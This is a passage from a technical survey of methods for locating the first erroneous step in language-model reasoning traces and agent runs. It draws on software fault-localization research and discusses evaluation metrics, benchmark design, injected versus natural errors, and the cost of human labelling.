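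DeFA identified the labelled step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. When the final judge was given the same candidate steps and evidence but not the links by which errors spread, this fell to 40.2%. That is good evidence that the links help a judge choose between steps it has already read. Long runs remain difficult. DeFA identified the labelled step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, though this was still more than any method Deng and colleagues compared it with.

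### Can dependence be read from a trace?

These methods all assume that the trace, or a model's reading of it, shows which steps depend on which. Program slicing gives some idea of how often a model would get this wrong, because each slice has a definite right answer. *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models left out parts of the correct slice. They might keep an "if" branch but omit its "else", or miss how two statements in a loop affect each other. Current models are probably better at this, but prose reasoning gives them fewer clues about dependence than code does.

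Using attention avoids having to ask a model what a step used, but attention may not show this either. In SOAP's tests on the generated Who&When runs, the earliest group of attention layers worked best for one reading model, while a late group worked best for the other. If attention were a direct record of dependence, the choice of layers would probably matter less. The reading model may also differ from the model that produced the run, in which case its attention shows which earlier text helps it process a step, not what the original agent relied on.

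Models also restate facts without saying where they came from. Suppose that in a much longer version of the pens trace, the model misreads the price at step 2, tries several approaches and then, at step 60, writes "each pack is $3, so six packs cost $18". The model may have copied the price from step 2, or it may have misread the problem again. The text is the same in both cases. ARBOR's code always attaches a step with no stated source to the branch where the model is currently working, which is a reasonable guess but may be wrong.

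Step 2 is the earliest incorrect step either way, so this ambiguity matters little when labelling steps. It matters more when repairing the trace, because correcting step 2 may leave a second misreading in place. Determining whether the final answer causally depended on either step requires an intervention, because the links alone can't show it.

Links are also harder to find when a fact is used long after it appears. FALAT summarizes a run in separate windows, and Rafi and colleagues warn that it may miss dependences between windows. DeFA adds summaries of the other segments, but a summary may omit a detail that a later step used.

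One remedy is to have the model state each step's inputs as it writes. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) uses prompts in which every step has a name, stated inputs and an output. A researcher can then run one step in isolation and measure whether its results change. If they do, the step also used something outside its stated inputs. This tests the links between steps instead of assuming them, but it requires access to the model and a trace in the right format, so it doesn't work on existing logs.

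## Accuracy: how localization methods are tested and where the tests mislead

Researchers measure a localization method's accuracy by running it on programs or traces whose errors someone has already located. The measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule, where the errors came from and who located them. Software engineers have found that each of these can make a method look better than it is, and benchmarks for reasoning traces involve the same choices.

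### Measures of success

A fault localization method usually returns a ranked list, and researchers score the method by where the fault appears in that list. The most popular measure, according to Pearson and colleagues, is the EXAM score, which divides the faulty statement's position by the number of statements in the program, so lower scores are better. Top-n is the share of faults ranked in the first n places, and wasted effort is the number of correct statements ranked ahead of the fault.

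These measures can disagree. Suppose two methods rank the steps in 200-step traces that each contain one wrong step. Method A always ranks the wrong step tenth. Method B ranks it first in 80% of the traces and 150th in the rest.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average EXAM score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average wasted effort | 9 steps | 30 steps |
| Top-1 | 0% | 80% |
| Top-5 | 0% | 80% |
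| Top-10 | 100% | 80% |

Method A looks three times as good on the EXAM score, but it never ranks the faulty step first. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, consider top-n more meaningful because a developer will look only at the first five or ten entries, while the EXAM score depends mostly on the rest of the list. The EXAM score also doesn't show how much there is to read. A score of 0.05 means reading 10 steps in a trace of 200, but 500 statements in a program of 10,000.

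Many methods for reasoning traces output a single step, so researchers usually report exact first-error accuracy, the share of traces in which that step is the one labelled as the first error. For a method that ranks steps, this is the same as top-1 accuracy. Near misses count as wrong, so a method that always picked the step just after the mistake would score 0%, even though a reader using its output would find the mistake almost at once.

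A useful checker must also recognize traces that have no error. The ProcessBench score, called F1, therefore combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of incorrect solutions in which the checker names the exact earliest error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A checker that never reports an error has b = 1 but a = 0, so its F1 is 0. In the PRO experiments described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the same share of errors with PRO as with a single judgment of the whole trace, but it accepted more of the correct solutions. Its F1 was therefore 87.4% with PRO and 80.0% without.

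Fan and colleagues use a more lenient rule for agents. They pool all runs and count the checker as correct on an error-free run if it reports no error. If half the runs were error-free, a checker that never reported an error would score 50%. This may partly explain why Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.4% on 250 runs from a question-answering task, close to the 60.0% scored by a Llama model more than 20 times larger. The agents had answered correctly in 161 of those runs.

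### Ties, omissions and faults in several places

When several statements have the same suspiciousness score, their order in the list is arbitrary. Pearson and colleagues give each of them the average position of the group. Zou and colleagues object that this is too harsh when several of the tied statements are faulty, because a programmer will probably reach one of them sooner. If t statements tie from position s onwards and f of them are faulty, their formula for the expected position of the first faulty one simplifies to

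s + (t − f) / (f + 1).

In the version of the pens example where steps 2 to 5 tie for first place and only step 2 is wrong, the expected position of step 2 is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. Choosing the earliest tied step would give the correct answer, but the rule that Ge and colleagues used for agents would count the result as a miss because it accepts only an untied first place.

Omissions are a bigger problem. In 30% of real bug fixes, according to Pearson and colleagues, the programmer only adds code, so the faulty program contains no faulty statement to find. They count any place where the missing code could go as correct, and they identified these places by hand for every such fault. One bug needed a third check added to a series of two. The programmer put it last, but it could also have gone first or between the other two, so any of the three places counts.

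Agents that stop too early raise the same difficulty. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) labels the error in such a run at the last step the agent completed. A language model told to check each step detected 48 of 50 early stops but named the labelled step in only 8 of them. In most of the other cases, it gave a step beyond the end of the run. When it detected an error in a step the agent did take, it always named the right step (209 of 209). Its low score on early stops therefore comes mostly from the labelling rule.

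A fault can also cover several statements, as it does in 76% of real fixes. On 395 real faults, the best method had an average EXAM score of 0.040 when finding any one of the faulty statements was enough, and 0.191 when it had to find all of them. For a trace with two independent mistakes, a test can likewise require a method to find either one or both.

A method may leave the faulty statement out of its ranking. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016), the longer version of the Pearson study, gives such a statement the average position of all the unranked statements. If a method ranks 900 of 1,000 statements and misses the fault, the fault is counted in 950th place. Leaving these cases out would favour methods that can rank only part of a program.

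### Ten published claims tested again

Many studies of fault localization use artificial faults, which researchers create by changing a correct program by hand or with a mutation tool. These faults are easy to produce, and researchers know exactly where they are. Pearson and colleagues asked whether artificial faults show which methods work best on real bugs. They took ten published claims that one method is better than another and tested each on both kinds of fault.

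The real faults came from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. It includes a faulty version, a fixed version and the developers' tests for each bug. Pearson and colleagues created the artificial faults by mutating the statements that the developer's fix had changed. The artificial faults were therefore in the same parts of the same programs as the real ones, and the same tests detected them. After discarding faults that had no counterpart or took too long to analyse, they had 310 real faults and 2,995 artificial ones.

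Op in the table is the formula that Pearson and colleagues call Op2. The Barinel formula scores a statement by the failure rate of the tests that execute it.

| Published claim | On artificial faults | On real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai is better than Tarantula | Confirmed | No significant difference |
| Barinel is better than Ochiai | Reversed | No significant difference |
| Barinel is better than Tarantula | Confirmed | No significant difference |
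| Op is better than Ochiai | Confirmed | Reversed |
| Op is better than Tarantula | Confirmed | No significant difference |
| DStar is better than Ochiai | Confirmed | No significant difference |
| DStar is better than Tarantula | Confirmed | No significant difference |
| Metallaxis is better than Ochiai | Confirmed | Reversed |
| MUSE is better than Op | Reversed | Reversed |
| MUSE is better than Tarantula | Reversed | Reversed |

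Pearson and colleagues confirmed seven of the ten claims on artificial faults, although only three of those seven differences were more than negligible. They confirmed none of the claims on real faults. The smaller number of real faults doesn't explain this, because the differences on artificial faults were still significant when they averaged the artificial results for each real fault, so that both sets had 310 data points.

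The way the artificial faults were made partly explains this. If a mutation tool creates a fault by changing a + b to a − b, the same tool can change it back. This helped MUSE and Metallaxis rank many artificial faults in the top five, although MUSE did so badly on others that its average EXAM score was still the worst of the seven methods. But a single mutation repairs almost no real faults. MUSE's average EXAM score worsened from 0.078 on artificial faults to 0.206 on real ones, and Metallaxis fell from first place to sixth.

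The choice of measure also affects the result for Metallaxis. It ranked the fault higher than Ochiai did for 168 of the 310 real faults and lower for 124, but it did so badly on some faults that its average EXAM score was almost twice Ochiai's. When Pearson and colleagues ranked the seven methods on each fault and averaged those ranks, Metallaxis came first on real faults and MUSE still came last.

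The choice of formula, the focus of most earlier papers, made little difference. On real faults, it explained at most 2% of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for differences in difficulty between faults.

### Comparing the families

Zou and colleagues compared seven families of methods on 357 real faults from Defects4J. The table shows one method from each family and a combination of all of them.

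| Method | Information it uses | Top-1 | Top-10 | EXAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | Which statements each test runs | 4% | 44% | 0.033 |
| Metallaxis | Effects of mutations | 6% | 36% | 0.118 |
| Dynamic slicing | Dependences in the failing run | 2% | 24% | 0.208 |
| Stack trace | Functions active at a crash | 6% | 11% | 0.311 |
| Predicate switching | Effects of reversing a condition | 1% | 6% | 0.331 |
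| BugLocator | Words shared with the bug report | 0% | 1% | 0.212 |
| Bugspots | Past fixes to each file | 0% | 0% | 0.465 |
| All combined | All of the above and related methods | 20% | 57% | 0.017 |

Ochiai rarely ranks the fault first, partly because statements that always run together get the same score. It ranks the fault in the top ten much more often. The combined method, a model trained to rank statements using all the methods' scores, ranked 72 faults first, compared with 24 for the best single method.

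Combining families of methods works because they succeed on different faults. Only two of 55 pairs of methods had significantly correlated results, and the methods in each of those two pairs came from the same family. Stack traces, for example, ranked the fault first for 22% of crashes but contain no information about other failures. A combination might help with reasoning traces for the same reason, since repeated samples, prefix success rates and a judge's reading of the text are different kinds of evidence.

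### Tests written with knowledge of the fix

Real faults can still give misleading results if the tests contain information that a developer would not have had at the time. In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues traced the history of the 1,655 tests that reveal 809 of the Defects4J bugs. After the bugs were reported, developers added 55% of these tests and changed another 22%. Many of the new tests were part of the fix and had the bug report's number in their names.

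They then ran the same methods on the last version of each program before the bug report. For 118 bugs whose tests developers later changed, Ochiai ranked a faulty statement first in 49 cases on the Defects4J version and in 3 on the earlier version. The average rank of the first faulty statement worsened from 714 to 2,965.

Knowledge of the fix may not explain the whole difference. Results also fell for 105 bugs whose tests nobody had changed, and the number of these bugs for which Ochiai ranked the faulty code first dropped from 10 to 2. For at least one of them, developers had changed the code that prepares the tests but not the test itself. The earlier versions may also contain failing tests unrelated to the reported bug.

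A smaller but cleaner study, *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018), compared tests built from users' original reports of 100 Defects4J bugs with the tests that developers committed with the fixes. The developers had adopted only 20% of the users' tests unchanged. The users' tests ran more of the code around the fault and checked the results less strictly. Localization methods were more likely to rank a faulty statement near the top when they used the developers' tests. But the differences between methods were insignificant with either kind of test, so the developers' tests mainly inflate the accuracy figures.

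For reasoning traces, the closest equivalent is to give a judge the correct answer. Researchers usually have it, but someone checking a new result does not. On Who&When, having the answer made GPT-4o more accurate when it judged one step at a time, so results with and without the answer should be ranked separately.

### The place of the fix and the place of the fault

Defects4J and similar collections take the location of a fault from the developer's fix. Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues question this practice in *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization*. One of their examples is a mail program that writes past the end of a buffer, a fixed block of memory. A developer fixed it in line 6 by lowering the limit on how much text the program writes. But the developers who diagnosed the bug placed its cause in line 3, where the program reserves too little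 memory.

In about half of the bugs for which the cause and the fix could be compared, the two had no statement in common. Yet in a survey of papers from 2017 to 2022, 76% of the relevant experiments used the fix as the location of the fault. Many experiments also assumed that finding one faulty statement is enough, or that all the faulty statements are next to each other.

Soremekun and colleagues tested 19 methods on 352 bugs in C programs with and without these assumptions. Their score is the share of the program that a developer doesn't have to read. Dropping the assumption about fixes lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.65, and dropping the assumption that one faulty statement is enough lowered it from 0.81 to 0.73. For Kulczynski2, dropping all three lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.60, so the developer would have to read 40% of the program instead of 18%.

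Research on agents has the same ambiguity between cause and repair, because correcting a step other than the original mistake can often save a run, as in the ReplayRCA experiments. A benchmark that gets its labels by repairing runs may therefore mark a method wrong for identifying the step where the mistake began.

### Benchmarks for reasoning traces and agents

Most benchmarks for reasoning use natural errors, which models made while trying to solve a problem. The ProcessBench experts discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because they could not agree on them. The remaining errors are probably easier to locate than average, so accuracy on ProcessBench may overstate accuracy on all solutions. DeltaBench, from 2025, has human labels for errors in longer traces by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

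Who&When, with 184 failed runs, is the usual benchmark for agents. Reported accuracy over all its runs has risen from 29.4% with FAMAS to 52.7% with DeFA. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for DeFA's result is about 45% to 60%. The hand-built part has only 58 runs, so one run changes the result by 1.7 percentage points. Many published differences between methods are too small to mean much on a benchmark this small.

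Several successors are no larger. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 115 runs in AgentRx, 148 in TRAIL and 102 in TrajAudit. It also introduces SearchAuditBench, which has 1,243 failed web searches by eight open models, averaging 73 messages each. Each label marks the earliest decision that established the failure, and a short window around it contains the other acceptable answers. The best method has GPT-5.5 read each run in three different ways and then weigh the three reports. It named the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step in the window in 58.7%, compared with 38.3% and 51.9% for a single reading by the same model.

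Only one annotator labelled each of these runs, so agreement between annotators cannot be measured. A language model first proposed where the error might be, which could bias the labels towards errors that language models notice. The benchmark also leaves out failures whose cause the annotators could not identify from the log.

Liang and colleagues also tested the diagnoses without labels, by restarting failed searches at the suspected step with advice on what to change. This fixed 17.4% of one agent's failures, compared with 9.4% for a fresh attempt. Restarting at the same step with only a general hint to reconsider fixed 5.6%. This kind of test avoids disputes over labels, but here the quality of the advice mattered more than the location.

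AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, has 1,000 successful and failed runs by five models, with all 8,509 steps labelled. Two people labelled every run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.767. This implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance.

Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode was the best of 20 models. It labeled 81.6% of steps the same way the annotators did, but its first-error accuracy was 65.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that finding the source of a chain of errors is harder than seeing that later steps are wrong.

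It is hard to say how far 65.8% is from the best possible score. Annotators can agree on most single steps but much less often on the first error, because one early disagreement is enough to change it. If disagreements were independent across steps, two annotators would agree on every step of an average-length run here (8.5 steps) only 38% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because annotators who disagree about one step tend to disagree about the steps that depend on it. But the reviewers of the physics solutions described at the start chose the same first wrong step only about half the time, so 100% may not be a realistic target.

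The annotators could also see labels suggested by three language models. To check whether the suggestions influenced them, Fan and colleagues had a different group label 100 of the runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.1% of steps, so any influence was probably small.

Some benchmarks select for difficulty. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected ten models' reasoning about documents and built its test set from 437 traces on which three language-model judges disagreed. Pairs of annotators then decided whether the documents supported each step, with a kappa of 0.82. Scores on this test set should be lower than on ordinary traces, whereas the selection in ProcessBench and SearchAuditBench should make scores higher. A method can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks even if it works equally well on both kinds of task.

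### Injected errors

Researchers can plant an error in a correct trace instead of looking for natural errors. In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for long traces because some kinds of natural error are much rarer than others. They used GPT-5.4 to remove traces that already contained errors, choose where to insert a new one and rewrite the text around it. Human reviewers then discarded incoherent or ambiguous cases. The resulting benchmark, LensBench, has 130 traces.

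The best model on LensBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had an overall F1 of 82.3%. This F1 combines precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score. It also overstates how well the model finds logical errors, which matter most to someone looking for the first wrong step. The model scored 98.5% on unsafe content and 87.0% on needless repetition, but only 60.3% on logical errors, more than half of which it missed.

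Mohammadi's benchmark simulates a customer-support desk. A script handles each request correctly, then a program changes one step and replays the run. This gives 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, all with certain labels. Because every faulty run comes from a known clean run, Mohammadi can take the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtract the share of clean originals that it flags.

This subtraction can reverse the conclusion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean one, so its flags didn't distinguish between them. It still identified the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it would have looked like a good judge on a benchmark that contains only failed runs, such as Who&When.

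The table summarizes the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of errors | Who located the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | Natural | Up to five experts per solution |
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Natural | Three experts |
| AgentProcessBench | 1,000 runs | Natural | Two people per run; 89.1% agreement on steps |
| SearchAuditBench | 1,243 failed runs | Natural | One person per run, after suggestions from a model |
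| GRACE (test set) | 437 traces | Natural | Two people per trace; kappa 0.82 |
| LensBench | 130 traces | Injected by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, with human review |
| trajectory-judge | 400 runs, 300 of them faulty | Injected by a program | Certain, because the program made the change |

### Do injected errors mislead in the same way as artificial faults?

MUSE and Metallaxis ranked many artificial faults near the top partly because the kind of edit that had created a fault could also undo it. Similarly, a language model may easily notice an error that another language model inserted. An injected error can also clash with the text around it, which the original model wrote while reasoning correctly. A natural misreading, such as the $3 price in the pens trace, fits everything that follows. A judge that tends to misread the problem in the same way as the model that wrote the trace may also miss the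 error.

Mohammadi provides some direct evidence that natural errors can be harder to detect than injected ones. A language model handled 60 requests at the simulated support desk, and a rule checker found errors in 13 of the runs, all of them cases where the agent had stopped too early. A judge told to check each step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops. In the natural errors, the agent had usually looked up the order and then replied as if it had dealt with the request, which the injected errors never imitated. With only 13 runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%, still below the 88% for injected errors. However, the same model acted as both agent and judge, and a different judge might have noticed more.

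However, the sharpest reversals in the Pearson study involved mutation-based methods, which gain an advantage from injected errors because they try to undo an edit. A method that measures prefix success rates doesn't do this, so it may not gain the same advantage. A language model can also write a much more natural mistake than a tool that swaps a plus for a minus. Experts often disagree about where natural errors are, and inaccurate labels can also put methods in the wrong order. Some questions require injected errors. For example, the tests with number triangles could show how PRO's accuracy changes with the distance an error spreads only because the researchers controlled that distance.

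Injected errors are useful for testing what a method can detect under controlled conditions. We have much less reason to trust them for choosing between methods or predicting how often a method will succeed on real traces.

An experiment modelled on the Pearson study could settle the question. It would start with several hundred natural failures where independent annotators agree on the first wrong step. The researchers would correct that step in each failure and have the original model continue until it produced a sound solution. They would then plant several different errors at the same step and let the same model continue from each, so that the later text followed from the planted error. Each natural error would then have planted counterparts on the same problem, at the same position and in the same model's style.

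The next stage would be to run at least one method from each family and a few language-model judges on both sets. The natural set should be large. If exactly one of two methods is correct on 30% of the traces, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 300 traces, compared with 7 points on the 58 hand-built runs of Who&When. The annotators should also label a sample of the injected traces, without knowing which traces are injected, to show how much of any difference comes from uncertain labels.

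Researchers could use injected errors to choose between methods, even if the accuracy figures were too high, as long as the methods ranked in the same order on real errors. That order changed for software. If it also changed for reasoning traces, results from injected errors would be little help in choosing a method for real traces.

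## Labelling cost: how many human judgments localization saves

An experiment like this would need several hundred traces with reliable human labels, which are expensive. A localization method might reduce the cost by selecting which steps people judge. The savings depend on what the labels are for and how much of the trace a person has to read anyway.

### What human labels cost

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, then removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks the labeller could not complete. Labellers first judged several alternatives for each next step, but this was slow and repetitive, so for about 95% of the final dataset they judged whole solutions instead. They were given the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, each labeller had to judge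 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time.

When labellers were given whole solutions, they stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues point out that when there is no answer to check against, a person can only reject a solution by finding a mistake in it. Recording where the first mistake occurs therefore adds little work, and stopping there saves the time needed to judge later steps.

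Later projects give a better idea of the time involved. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematical experts to judge every step of 200 solutions by three leading models to recent olympiad problems. With three rounds of review, the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had software engineers mark every error in 148 agent runs. The table compares these two projects with Who&When, using the $20 an hour that *MAADBench* (2026) assumes in its cost comparison.

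| Collection | What people marked | Working time per trace | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | Every step | Over 2.5 hours | Over $50 |
| TRAIL | Every error | About 1 hour 55 minutes | $38 |
| Who&When | The responsible agent and step | About 27 minutes | $9 |

People with advanced degrees in mathematics probably earn much more than $20 an hour, so the first figure is likely far too low. In TRAIL, the first annotator needed about 35 minutes per run and four reviewers needed 20 minutes each, so review took more than twice as much total time as the original labelling.

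Annotators spend much of their time gathering context. When an agent in Who&When failed to find something on the web, the annotator had to visit the same pages to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Zhang and colleagues report that each of their three annotators was still unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Expensive labels can also be wrong or ambiguous. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that TRAIL's labels do not always mark where the error began. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) had a reference solution and could run the code, but their agreement on the critical step had a kappa of only 0.73.

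*MAADBench* avoids labelling by hand by generating tasks together with their labels. Agents solve escape-room puzzles in which a program already has the correct result of each action, so labelling another run takes almost no extra work. This only works for tasks designed this way.

### Labels from continuations

The usual way to avoid human labels for mathematics problems with known answers is to sample continuations. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model complete each solution eight times from every step. A step's hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and its soft label is the fraction of completions that do (the prefix success rate). They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

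They also judged 160 steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were correct 86% of the time. The labels became less accurate with more completions, probably for the same reason as the bisection rule that accepts a prefix after a single success.

Those 160 steps came from grade-school problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested harder problems by training the same kind of reward model on labels from three sources. The continuation labels and the judge's labels covered the same solutions. The last two columns show how often each reward model found the earliest error in incorrect ProcessBench solutions.

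| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found, grade-school | Errors found, Omni-MATH (olympiad level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1% | 62.3% | 12.1% |
| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 53.1% | 29.8% |

Continuations gave the best labels for easy problems and the worst for hard ones. Human labels gave the best overall result with less than a third of the data. But when the reward models chose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with continuation labels slightly ahead. This makes sense because choosing a solution depends on the chance of a right answer, which continuation labels measure.

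*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked continuation labels against the human labels in ProcessBench. The continuation labels often came too early on problems that the model rarely solved, and tended to come too late on problems that it usually solved, though usually by only a few steps.

The method therefore labels a wrong solution only if the model usually solves that problem. It also gives partial credit to the steps just before the apparent error, since the real mistake may be among them. This took 6% of the computation of ordinary continuation labelling and raised a reward model's F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9% to 59.1%.

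Researchers often filter noisy labels with a model judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge's label and the label from continuations marked the error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. *Athena* (2025) instead keeps the step labels on which two completing models, one weak and one strong, agree.

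Filtering is less suitable for long traces. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a judge's verdicts match the step labels less often as traces get longer, so the filter removes many of the long ones. The remaining training data underrepresents long traces, which are the hardest for people to check.

Recent audits still find errors in automatic labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 labels from a pipeline based on continuations and corrected 46 (10%). In *PRO-Step* (2026), where a language model supplied the labels, people agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50 runs. A stronger model also audited the labels and agreed closely with them on answers (kappa 0.82) but hardly at all on reasoning steps (kappa 0.12), although reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audited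 steps.

Even a 10% error rate is a serious problem for finding the first wrong step, because a single false alarm on an earlier step will be mistaken for it.

### Choosing which traces to label

People can also save work by labelling only the most informative traces, which is called active learning. Lightman and colleagues mainly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model. In each of these, the reward model must have misjudged at least one step. They estimate that each label was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

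Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, label only the solutions for which the reward model's scores are uncertain. Their model has many small scoring units that share one network. A solution is selected for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is too close to the middle of the range or the units' scores vary too much. On 100,000 solutions, this method matched the ProcessBench F1 of training on all the labels while using half of them. Its F1 at that point was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of random selection.

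They then selected from more than a million further solutions. The final reward model scored 75.0%, 1.5 points higher than a Qwen model whose labels cost an estimated 16 times as much.

Selecting by uncertainty misses mistakes that the reward model rates as correct with high confidence, such as a misreading that looks like a normal first step. The rule that Lightman and colleagues use can find these mistakes, but only in problems with a known answer.

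A model supplied the labels in both experiments that measured the savings. People might save less time than these figures suggest, because solutions that confuse a reward model probably also take a person longer to judge.

### Algorithmic debugging

Ehud Shapiro developed a more direct way to reduce the number of human judgments, called algorithmic debugging, in his doctoral research in the early 1980s. A tool records every sub-result a failing program computed and asks the programmer whether selected ones are correct. *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) gives the example of a program that should sort 1 and 3 but returns 3, 1.

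| Question to the programmer | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does sorting 1, 3 give 3, 1? | No |
| Does sorting 3 alone give 3? | Yes |
| Does inserting 1 into the list 3 give 3, 1? | No |
| Does inserting 1 into an empty list give 1? | Yes |

The insertion in the third question is wrong, but the smaller insertion it relies on is right. The bug must therefore be in the rule for inserting a number, where a comparison is reversed, and the programmer did not have to look at the code to locate it.

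The tool arranges the sub-results in a tree, with each result above the ones that went into it. If the programmer says a result is correct, the tool discards it and everything below it; if the programmer says it is wrong, the tool keeps only that result and everything below it. Under Shapiro's divide-and-query strategy, the tool asks about the result whose subtree is closest to half the size of the remaining tree.

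Insa and Silva tested their improved version on 28 programs, placing the bug at every possible point. For a tree of 198 results, it needed about 8 questions on average, compared with about 100 for asking about one result after another. A smaller tree of 129 results took about 16 questions, probably because its shape made it hard to divide evenly. Their version can also weight each result by how likely it is to be faulty. Suspiciousness scores could supply these weights, so that each question would halve the total suspicion instead of the number of steps.

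For the pens trace, the labeller might first check whether the total of $18 is right. It isn't, so the labeller checks the two values used to compute it and finds that six packs is right but $3 per pack is wrong. The price depends only on the problem, not on an earlier step, so the search ends at step 2.

This works only if the links between steps are correct and each question makes sense without the rest of the trace. A person can check the result of inserting 1 into a list at a glance, but many reasoning steps depend on earlier definitions. Also, if two errors cancel and give a correct result, the person answers yes and the tool discards both. That may not matter when looking for the cause of a failure, but it could make someone labelling steps miss the first wrong one.

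A language model could answer the questions instead of a person. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses one to debug logic programs that solve abstract puzzles. But the model examines a formal derivation, which, unlike a reasoning trace in prose, records the exact links between results.

### A budget for 200 steps

Suppose a 200-step trace contains one wrong step, which is equally likely to be anywhere. A person who reads in order and stops at the mistake makes about 100 judgments on average.

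Suppose a localization method lists five suspect steps, and the list contains the wrong step 70% of the time. The person judges all five and, if none is wrong, reads the trace from the beginning. This takes 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35 judgments on average, a saving of 65%.

In general, a list of k steps that contains the mistake with probability p takes about k + (1 − p) × 100 judgments.

| Suspects on the list | Chance that the list contains the mistake | Average judgments |
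|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 55 |
| 5 | 70% | 35 |
| 5 | 90% | 15 |
| 10 | 80% | 30 |

Adding a suspect step to the list is worthwhile if it raises the chance of including the mistake by more than one percentage point. A list of five saves work if it contains the mistake more than 5% of the time, while five random steps would contain it only 2.5% of the time.

Few methods have shown a 70% success rate on traces this long. On agent runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's single answer matched the human label 17.2% of the time. A single suspect that is correct that often would lower the average only to about 84 judgments, though a longer list of suspects from the same method might lower it further.

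Errors also aren't spread evenly. The *Hard2Verify* solutions usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps. If the average mistake in the 200-step trace were at step 40, reading in order would take 40 judgments and using the 70% list would take 17. The percentage saved would be similar, but the list would save only 23 judgments instead of 65.

### Earlier steps and context

These figures count the work of finding any wrong step, not necessarily the first. If the person confirms that step 130 on the list is wrong, there could still be a mistake at step 12. To certify step 130 as the first wrong step, someone has to judge the 129 steps before it or trust another method's verdict on them. If a person judges them all, localization no longer saves any work, because the total is again about 100 judgments on average, plus any made on later suspects that turned out to be correct.

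Dependence links can reduce the number of steps a person has to judge. If step 130 relies on 12 earlier steps, directly or through other steps, a person can judge those 12 and step 130 itself, 13 judgments in all, to find out whether the mistake began at step 130 or came from one of the earlier steps. This is enough to trace that mistake, but an unrelated one could still occur earlier.

Reading for context also takes time. Suppose a full judgment takes two minutes and skimming a step for context takes 15 seconds. If the five suspects are at random positions, the last is at about step 167 on average, so the person has to skim about 162 other steps.

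| Work | Average time |
|---|---|
| Skimming the other steps | 40 minutes |
| Judging five suspects | 10 minutes |
| Reading in order after a miss (30% of traces) | 60 minutes |
| Total with the list | 110 minutes |
| Reading in order from the start | 200 minutes |

The saving falls from 65% to 45%, and it disappears if skimming takes 48 seconds per step. Algorithmic debugging has the same problem, because eight questions about scattered steps can require reading most of the trace. A method that shows each suspect step with the steps it depends on would reduce the reading, if it finds the right steps.

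### Proposal, filter or final label

If the list is only a proposal, the saving depends on what the person has to certify. Someone who only needs to reject a trace can do so after finding a wrong step, which takes 35 judgments on average. Annotators building a benchmark of first wrong steps still have to read everything up to the mistake. For example, the annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) saw suggestions from three models but also received the full runs, which averaged 119.7 steps in one part of the collection.

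Proposals can still make annotators faster. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a model answers the same questions about each step as the annotator, who can overrule it. The model takes three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call. Huang and colleagues measured agreement between two models on just 22 answers, but did not measure how much time annotators saved.

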